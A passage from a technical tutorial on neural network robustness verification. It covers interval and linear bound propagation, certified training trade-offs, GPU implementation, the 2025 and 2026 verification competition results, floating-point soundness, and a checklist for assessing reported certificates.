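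A verifier can also calculate how much each neuron adds to the excess at the input where the linear bound is worst. Each substitution raises the bound there by the size of the neuron's coefficient times the distance between the line and the neuron's true output. These amounts add up exactly to the difference between the bound and the network's output at that input. With the original ranges, the worst input is (1, 1), and the excess of 1 consists of 0.4 at z₃, 0.5 at z₄ and 0.1 at z₂. Tightening z₃ doesn't improve the bound, though, because it raises the coefficient of h₂ from 0.1 to 0.5, which increases the error at z₂ by the same 0.4. Calculating these amounts takes little compute and helps us decide which changes to test, but we have to rerun the verifier to find out how much a change improves the bound.

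On a real network, we would replace the bounds of a whole layer at a time, using α-CROWN or a solver. Sampling can show beforehand whether this could work:

1. Run a few thousand random inputs through the network and record each neuron's range, as PT-LiRPA does.
2. Put these ranges into a linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron.
3. Check whether the program proves the property.

Sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, and narrower ranges never loosen this program. If the program still fails with sampled ranges, it will fail with any sound pre-activation bounds, so the verifier needs joint constraints or splitting. If it succeeds, tighter early bounds are worth trying, but the result is not a proof.

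### Unstable neurons and widening intervals

Lost correlations and loose early bounds, the two causes of the single-neuron barrier described earlier, can make a bound loose. Salman and colleagues also point to the error that every unstable neuron adds. Some settings have other sources of looseness, such as geometric loss for Euclidean balls and separate worst cases in attention layers.

Counting the unstable neurons in each layer shows where relaxation errors arise. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, while most neurons in an IBP-trained network were always off. Loose bounds can inflate the count, because a computed range may include zero when the true range does not. If a neuron takes both signs across sampled inputs, it is unstable under any valid bounds, so tighter bounds can stabilize only the other neurons counted as unstable.

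Interval widths show where the ranges start to grow. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculate the growth that IBP produces in an untrained network. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs and the average size of a weight is E|W|, the affine step multiplies the average width by n·E|W|, and the ReLU halves it. The growth per layer is therefore

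(n/2)·E|W|

For Xavier initialization, a common default, this equals √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. But a wide interval is not necessarily loose. Doubling a layer's weights doubles both the exact and the computed range, so the useful quantity is their ratio.

### How width and depth loosen interval bounds

For networks without activation functions, Mao and colleagues calculate this ratio exactly. The section on intervals gave the two radii for a pair of linear layers, and the same formulas hold for any number of layers:

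exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε  IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

Mao and colleagues define the propagation tightness, τ, as the exact radius divided by IBP's radius. It equals 1 when IBP is exact, and 2/4 = 1/2 for the two-neuron example without its ReLUs.

Random weights make τ much smaller. If two layers have d neurons between them and independent standard normal weights, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products a_k b_k.

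1. For fixed values b_k, the sum is normal with standard deviation ‖b‖₂, which is close to √d. Its average absolute value is therefore about √(2d/π).
2. IBP adds up |a_k||b_k| instead. Each term averages 2/π, so the total averages 2d/π.

Dividing the first by the second gives

τ ≈ √(π/(2d))

This is about 0.125 for 100 neurons and 0.056 for 500. The positive and negative terms in the exact sum mostly cancel, and do so more completely as d grows, while the terms in IBP's sum never cancel.

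IBP bounds loosen exponentially with depth. With L layers of width at least d, τ is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For ten layers of 100 neurons, this limit is about 0.125⁵, so IBP's average radius is more than 30,000 times too large. Rescaling the weights doesn't change τ, because it multiplies both radii by the same factor.

Much of this carries over to ReLU networks. If the input box is so small that no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear on it, and we can leave out the neurons that are off. In a random network that is about half of them, which effectively halves d and raises τ by a factor of √2. For larger boxes the calculation is approximate. On a small MNIST network, the error was below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

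The law does not apply to zonotopes or full back-substitution, which handle affine layers exactly and lose precision only at unstable neurons, though those errors still pass through later layers. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) shows that a small error from the first layer can vanish or explode with depth, depending on the size of the weights. It also constructs networks on which using linear relaxation in every layer gives arbitrarily looser bounds than using intervals in the first layers and linear relaxation in the rest. A more elaborate method in an early layer can therefore make the final bound worse, which is another reason to test each replacement.

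### Smaller sets, splits and tighter early bounds

Shrinking the input set reduces both the number of unstable neurons and the relaxation error at each. For example, take the two-neuron network on a box of radius r around (0.5, 0). If r is at most 0.25, both neurons stay on, so CROWN has no relaxation error and returns the exact range, [1 − 2r, 1 + 2r]. IBP returns [1 − 4r, 1 + 4r]. Its excess width shrinks with r, but its range is still twice as wide as the exact one however small r is. A proof for a smaller set is a weaker result unless the verifier proves the property on enough smaller sets to cover the original.

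Splitting on a neuron removes that neuron's error in both of the resulting cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that the choice of neuron therefore determines how well the search scales. Splitting is suited to bounds where a few neurons cause the gap, because ten splits can produce as many as 1,024 cases.

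If the test by replacement points to an early layer, mixed-integer programs can make that layer's bounds exact, as *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes. They take much longer than bound propagation, so it makes sense to use them only on the layers the test identifies.

### Why loose bounds train better networks

When these remedies fail, a developer can train a different network. Certified training computes a lower bound on every margin at each step and minimizes the loss that those bounds imply, which is at least the worst-case loss over the input set. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training with tighter bounds gave worse networks, contrary to what we might expect. The table shows results for one convolutional MNIST architecture. The tightness score measures how much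 each method certifies, over a range of radii, on a normally trained network. The last column gives the share of images certified at ε = 0.3 after training with that method.

| Bounding method | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is always tighter than another, a perfect optimizer would certify at least as many inputs with the tighter one, so tightness itself is not harmful. The difficulty is with gradient descent, and they identify two properties that obstruct it.

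CROWN's lower bound can be discontinuous in the network's weights. For example, suppose a network computes 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x in [−1, 1] and one trainable parameter w. Its true minimum is 1 for every w from −1 to 1. CROWN's area rule uses slope 0 for w ≤ 0 and slope 1 for w > 0, so over this range its lower bound stays at 1 until w reaches 0, then drops to 0 and rises again as w increases. The bound's gradient is zero just below w = 0, so it doesn't reflect the coming drop. The IBP and DeepZ bounds have no such jumps.

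The other factor is sensitivity, or how the bounds change when the weights change. If we shift the first layer's weights by a multiple δ of the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable neuron, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow with each layer. For three affine layers of 100 neurons, the degree could be as high as 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

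The two properties fit the results, but they do not predict how much each method loses. On one fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, CROWN-IBP slightly outperformed IBP, 41.1% to 40.4%. Jovanović and colleagues also tried modified relaxations, but repairing one property usually damaged another, and none of the modifications outperformed IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss so that gradient descent can work with tight bounds.

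Mao and colleagues explain that IBP training pushes τ towards 1, which makes the loose method nearly exact. This restricts the signs of the weights, as described in the section on intervals, and so lowers ordinary accuracy. The next table gives their results for a small CIFAR-10 network, including two methods that use IBP only in part. IBP-R adds IBP bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty, and SABR is described below. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier work.

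| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | τ | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

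At the smaller radius, the network with τ = 0.033 has the best verified accuracy, so a stronger verifier can verify a network even when its interval bounds are loose. At the larger radius, the training methods with high τ do better.

### Starting from stable intervals

IBP training must start from a network whose intervals have not already exploded. Early methods trained without perturbations, then increased ε gradually, often over hundreds of epochs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor (n/2)·E|W| exactly 1. This stabilizes the interval widths but does not change τ.

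IBP training also favours neurons that are always off, because they block perturbations and have tight bounds. Too many such neurons limit what the network can represent. To counter this, Shi and colleagues normalize the values in every layer and add penalties for widening intervals and for an imbalance between neurons that are on and off. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 35.0% verified accuracy at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs, compared with 2,000 or more for earlier methods. The initialization did not help on its own, but combined with the penalties it lowered the average share of misclassified or uncertified images from 66.3% to 65.6%.

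Lyu and colleagues instead changed the activation function to one that resembles a ReLU but becomes flat again above a trainable threshold, so a neuron can resist perturbations without being off. With IBP training at the same radius, the change raised verified accuracy from 29.2% to 32.7%.

### Mixed training and current results

More recent methods combine IBP with attacks to weaken the restriction on the weights.

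- SABR uses an attack to find a damaging input, then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the whole input set.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP computes both losses on the whole input set and minimizes κ·(IBP loss) + (1 − κ)·(attack loss), with κ between 0 and 1.

These training losses are not sound upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but this does not affect the final certificates, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. Mao and colleagues found that shrinking SABR's box lowered τ and improved both ordinary and verified accuracy, up to a point. Networks trained with these losses need a strong verifier, which is why CROWN alone certified so much less than a complete verifier on the MTL-IBP network at the start of this section.

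Network depth and width also matter. For IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers. It kept rising as the layers were made up to 16 times wider, but by less and less. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised SABR's verified accuracy on test images from 62.8% to 63.3%.

Published comparisons can exaggerate progress when researchers tune older methods less carefully. *CTBENCH* (2024) retuned the main methods under equal conditions and found that the advantage of recent ones shrank significantly. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched more broadly for the best trade-offs between ordinary and verified accuracy. The table compares selected results from their search with those from the 2025 conference version of *CTBENCH*. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then verified accuracy.

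| Benchmark | Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | IBP | 98.5%, 93.8% | 98.5%, 94.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.7%, 93.9% | 98.7%, 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 67.5%, 56.0% | 69.2%, 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 80.2%, 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 79.9%, 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 48.5%, 35.3% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
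| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3%, 35.4% | 54.2%, 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 26.8%, 19.8% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0%, 27.7% | 39.8%, 30.7% |

Mixed training brings large gains at small radii. At ε = 8/255, it adds a few percentage points of ordinary accuracy but doesn't improve verified accuracy, which has barely moved from the 35.0% that Shi and colleagues reached in 2021. Ordinary accuracy is still far below that of conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, which exceed 95%.

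Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because both comparisons chose training settings by their results on the test images, as is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 settings on separate validation images, the trade-offs were worse in nearly every case.

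## Choosing and running a verifier

The exact range of the two-neuron example network is [0, 2], and the last column shows how close each method comes to it. The growth rates are for a fully connected network with L layers of p neurons each, with most neurons unstable. The memory figures exclude the weights.

| Method | What it keeps | Time | Memory | Input sets it suits | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
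| Product of layer norms | One Lipschitz constant | Lp², once per network | p | Euclidean balls | [−2.83, 2.83] |
| Intervals | One interval per neuron | Lp² | p | Boxes | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | One formula per neuron in shared symbols | L²p³ | Lp² | Boxes and line segments | [−1, 3] |
| Back-substitution with good slopes | Two linear bounds per neuron | L²p³ | p² | Any ℓp ball | [0, 3] |
| Semidefinite program, standard solver | Products of all pairs of neurons | (Lp)⁶ | (Lp)⁴ | Euclidean balls and boxes | [0, 2.41] |
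| Joint relaxation | Constraints on groups of neurons | Exponential in group size for exact hulls | Grows with the number of constraints | Boxes | [0, 2] |

Optimizing the slopes multiplies back-substitution time by the number of gradient steps, and branch and bound multiplies any method's time by the number of pieces.

The methods can come out in a different order on other networks. Only some orderings are theorems for ReLU networks:

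- Linear bounds with slope 0 at every unstable neuron are never looser than intervals, as Lyu and colleagues proved.
- Linear bounds with the best slopes are never looser than DeepZ's zonotope, because the zonotope is equivalent to using slope u/(u − l), which is one of the permitted slopes.
- A linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron is never looser than linear bounds with one lower line per neuron.
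- Adding joint constraints to that linear program can only tighten it.

Except for the comparison with intervals, these results assume that both methods use the same pre-activation bounds.

For other pairs, neither method is always better. On the example, intervals give the better lower bound, while zonotopes give the better upper bound. Intervals and CROWN's area rule show the same split. DeepZ certified more images than DeepPoly on some networks and fewer on others. Triangles are tighter than a semidefinite program for one neuron but looser for the two neurons in the example. Users can avoid choosing between two methods by running both and combining their bounds, as described earlier.

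### What to try first

If an attack finds no counterexample, the choice of verifier depends mainly on the input set and the size of the network.

- For a network with up to about ten inputs, such as a controller, split the input set and use a fast bound on each piece.
- For an ℓ∞ ball and a network of up to a few hundred thousand neurons, run CROWN, then α-CROWN, then branch and bound with cutting planes until the time runs out. If the network has only a few hundred neurons, an exact solver can tighten the pre-activation bounds first.
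- For a Euclidean ball, use a Lipschitz network if you can choose the architecture. For an existing ReLU network, use affine-image SDP-CROWN.
- If the developers trained the network with IBP, run IBP before anything slower.
- With millions of neurons, a single pass of intervals or linear bounds may be all that fits in memory. Expect proofs only for small input sets or for networks trained to be certifiable.

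Only IBP and CROWN-IBP are fast enough for a training loop, while a final certificate may justify minutes per input. The time limit can change which network appears more robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network had a verified accuracy of 66.0%, and 6.6% of its images timed out. A wider version had a verified accuracy of 60.3%, and 14.3% timed out. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

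### Back-substitution on a GPU

Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix products, which GPUs compute quickly. A verifier can substitute for all the neurons of a layer at once, with one row of coefficients per neuron. It can also process many input regions as one batch, as α,β-CROWN does.

If interval bounds already show that a neuron is stable, its row is unnecessary, because a tighter range would not change the later linear bounds. Skipping these rows saves most of the computation on a typical IBP-trained network, but little on a network where nearly all the neurons are unstable.

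Memory usually runs out before time does. VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, has 3.2 million in each of its first two convolutional layers. A full matrix of coefficients between those layers would have about 10¹³ entries and take 41 terabytes at four bytes each. But each neuron in the second layer depends on only a 3 × 3 window across 64 channels, or 576 values. Storing just the windows takes 7.4 gigabytes each for the upper and lower bounds, or about 15 gigabytes in total. The graphics cards in the verification competition have 16 or 24 gigabytes. A run that needs more memory than is available cannot finish unless the verifier processes the neurons in smaller groups, whereas a slow run can still finish overnight.

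*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how the storage changes during back-substitution. The network has seven inputs in a row, a convolution of width 3, a ReLU layer and another convolution of width 3, which leaves three outputs.

1. Each output starts as a weighted sum of three ReLU outputs. All three rows share the same weights, so the verifier stores three numbers.
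2. Replacing each ReLU with a line multiplies each weight by that neuron's slope. The windows are still three wide, but the rows no longer share values, so there are nine numbers.
3. Substituting the first convolution widens each window to five inputs, which gives 15 numbers.

The positions and widths of these windows depend only on the architecture, but general tools recompute them on the CPU in every run, and the GPU may have to wait for the result. Singh and colleagues' system, Scepter, computes them once and generates a program for that architecture. The program can then run with new weights or input regions, including all the pieces that input splitting produces.

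One obstacle was that ordinary back-substitution chooses which neurons to replace next by checking for nonzero coefficients, so it needs the coefficients' values first. Scepter uses the network's connections to choose instead. This can add replacements, but the added ones have zero coefficients, so they don't change the bound. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the generated program returns the same bounds as the general one.

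### Finishing an analysis and proving a property

In November 2026, Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16. The other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison completed neither, and the largest network any of them completed was ResNet34, with about 968,000 neurons. The table gives Scepter's average speedup (geometric mean) on DeepPoly runs that both tools completed.

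| Compared with | Hardware | Speedup for DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | GPU | 5.69 times |
| GPUPoly | GPU | 6.57 times |
| IVAN | GPU | 22.3 times |
| ERAN | CPU | 87.4 times |

A verifier can complete an analysis and return a bound too loose to prove anything, especially for a deep network that was not trained for certification. The number of properties proved is a better measure of usefulness than whether the analysis finishes. In a test with a limit of 25 seconds per property, input splitting with Scepter proved 68 properties that timed out with auto_LiRPA.

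A full DeepPoly analysis is not always necessary. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, which is built on auto_LiRPA, proved all 18 properties of a VGG-16 network. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, so most neurons in the early layers keep fixed values and need no bounds. The 18 proofs therefore do not show that VGG-16 is robust to small changes across the whole image.

### The main tools

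| Tool | Methods | When to consider it |
|---|---|---|
| ERAN | DeepZ and DeepPoly, among others | Reproducing earlier results |
| GPUPoly | DeepPoly on a GPU | Large ReLU networks, one pass per property |
| auto_LiRPA | IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN for general computation graphs | Unusual architectures, certified training, building a new verifier |
| α,β-CROWN | auto_LiRPA with attacks, splitting, cutting planes and exact solvers | A definite answer on a standard problem |
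| CORA | Zonotopes with input refinement and splitting, in MATLAB | Networks that control a moving system |
| ConstraintFlow with Neuton or Scepter | Any method that the user can write as rules for one neuron | Designing a new abstract domain or transformer |

Libraries such as ERAN and auto_LiRPA offer a fixed set of methods, and adding another takes expertise in GPU programming. ConstraintFlow is a language for writing a method's rules directly, and DeepPoly takes about 20 lines in it. ConstraintFlow alone could not run those rules on a real network. Singh and colleagues built Neuton, which translates the rules into programs that process whole layers. In their tests, a new method, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them. Scepter starts from Neuton's programs and runs them 12 to 44 times faster on average, depending on the method,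 with less than half the peak memory.

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the problem from a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file states the conditions that a counterexample must satisfy. To prove y < 2.5 on the example network, we would write that x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and that y ≥ 2.5. The answer "unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds, while "sat" means that the tool found a violation. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, can describe several networks in one problem, which is useful for proving that two networks agree.

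### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Both competitions ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional score, regardless of how many instances the benchmark contains. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the answer arrives before the timeout. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. The table combines main-track results from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for July 2026. Wrong answers include violations reported without a valid counterexample.

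| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Wrong answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 | 10 |
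| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 0 | 955 |

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines zonotopes, optimized slopes, exact solvers and branch and bound on a GPU.

A single benchmark can decide a verifier's place in the ranking. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its wrong answers on one set of sentence classifiers, where it also solved 89% of the instances correctly. The penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without them, it would have gained 89 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

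Tools also score points for correct answers they haven't proved. SobolBox samples the network and reports that a property holds if an optimizer finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. It still got full marks on two benchmarks because its answers were correct. NNV and n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go undetected. ACT's 200 results may all be correct, but it gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so I would want an independent check before relying on them.

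### What the rankings show about incomplete methods

The competition compares whole tools, including their attacks, splitting rules and engineering, so a high rank does not show that a tool's single-pass bounds are the tightest. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in the 2026 main track, 1,182 of them by finding a counterexample, which does not require bounds.

SuperSimple gives more direct evidence about incomplete methods. Konstantin Kaulen entered it as a baseline that runs only an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN. The table shows how many properties SuperSimple and the winner each proved on some of the benchmarks.

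| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 25 | 21 |
| Images distorted by a generative model | 64 | 53 |
| Sentence classifiers | 418 | 161 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 139 | 54 |
| Power-grid planning | 62 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 139 | 0 |
| All main-track benchmarks | 1,982 | 544 |

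Incomplete methods are almost enough for the first few benchmarks, but the collision-avoidance properties usually need splitting. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are misleading because the designers removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so timeouts rather than loose bounds may have caused some of its failures.

The best verifier overall may not be the best for a particular problem. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another. In the 2022 competition's category for fully connected networks, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other did not. If one verifier returns "unknown", a different kind of verifier is worth trying before a longer timeout.

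### Rounding errors

A sound method can still give a false certificate if the software rounds its numbers carelessly. Let B = 2²⁵ = 33,554,432, and consider a network that computes

h = ReLU(x + B), s = h − B, with x in [0, 1]

In exact arithmetic, s = x. In 32-bit floating point, the numbers just above B are 4 apart, so x + B rounds to B and s is 0 for every x. Interval propagation that rounds to the nearest number therefore returns [0, 0] and certifies s < 0.5. If the same network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, s reaches 1.

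An attacker who supplies a network for certification could exploit this by using s as a hidden switch. The verifier would find that the switch is always off, but some inputs would turn it on in the deployed system and change the prediction.

Directed rounding, the outward rounding described in the section on intervals, prevents the false certificate. The upper end of x + B becomes B + 4, and the range for s becomes [0, 4], which is loose but sound. A verifier that rounds to the nearest number can add an allowance for error instead. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

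n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (sum of the absolute values of the terms)

For a sum of 1,000 terms whose sizes add up to 10, the worst-case bound on 32-bit rounding error is about 0.0006, so a computed margin of 0.0001 would prove nothing by itself. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for GPUs. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. 64-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors much smaller but does not bound them.

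Directed rounding does not account for rounding in the deployed network, which can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring exact violations and once accepting violations to within 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, because each newly accepted counterexample counted against the tools that had reported the property as true. Some of those tools may have been right about the exact property. A certificate with a margin well above the rounding error avoids this problem.

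### Bugs and machine-checked soundness

Agate's 955 wrong answers came largely from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and the organizers' check caught them. A false proof is harder to detect because there is no single input to test.

Two competition benchmarks test verifiers for false proofs. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like the construction in the NP-hardness proof in the first section. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary attacks. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in 2026 was on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed.

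Users can also test a verifier by evaluating the network at sampled inputs and checking that the values lie within the computed bounds. ACT does this automatically. Any value that falls outside its bounds by more than rounding can explain reveals an error, but passing the test does not prove that the verifier is sound.

Machine-checked proofs can rule out some errors. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* introduced ProveSound, which checks rules written in ConstraintFlow. ProveSound represents an arbitrary network with symbols and uses a solver to determine whether a rule could exclude a value that a neuron can take. If the check succeeds, the rule is sound for every architecture. Separate mathematical proofs show that Neuton translates the rules faithfully and that Scepter preserves the bounds. Scepter's proof assumes exact arithmetic and correct low-level GPU routines,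 so it doesn't rule out rounding errors or bugs in those routines. TorchLean, described in the first section, checks bounds in Lean.

Another approach is for the verifier to output a proof of each result, which a much smaller program can check. The user then has to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

### Checking a reported certificate

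1. Confirm that the certified network is the one in use, with the same weights and preprocessing. Look for simplifications, such as a missing normalization step.
2. Find the norm and the radius, and check whether the radius applies before or after pixel rescaling. An ε of 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 is 0.0078 on a scale of 0 to 1.
3. Read the exact property. Ruling out one rival class is weaker than ruling out all of them.
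4. Check that "verified" means a sound proof for every input, rather than a failed attack, a sampled range or a probabilistic guarantee.
5. Look for the number of properties proved. Completed runs, neuron counts and speedups do not show that the bounds were tight enough.
6. Find out which inputs the percentage covers. Some authors count all test images, others only those classified correctly, and some benchmarks leave out the easy cases.
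7. Compare the verified share with the attack bound and the number of timeouts, and note the time limit and hardware.
8. Check whether the authors chose the training settings or verifier settings on the same test images.
9. Compare the smallest certified margin with the possible rounding error, and check whether the tool used directed rounding or an error allowance.
10. Check how the tool's version performed on problems with known answers. For an important result, repeat the proof with a verifier that shares as little code as possible with the original. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN are separate programs, for example, while SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both depend on auto_LiRPA and could share its bugs.
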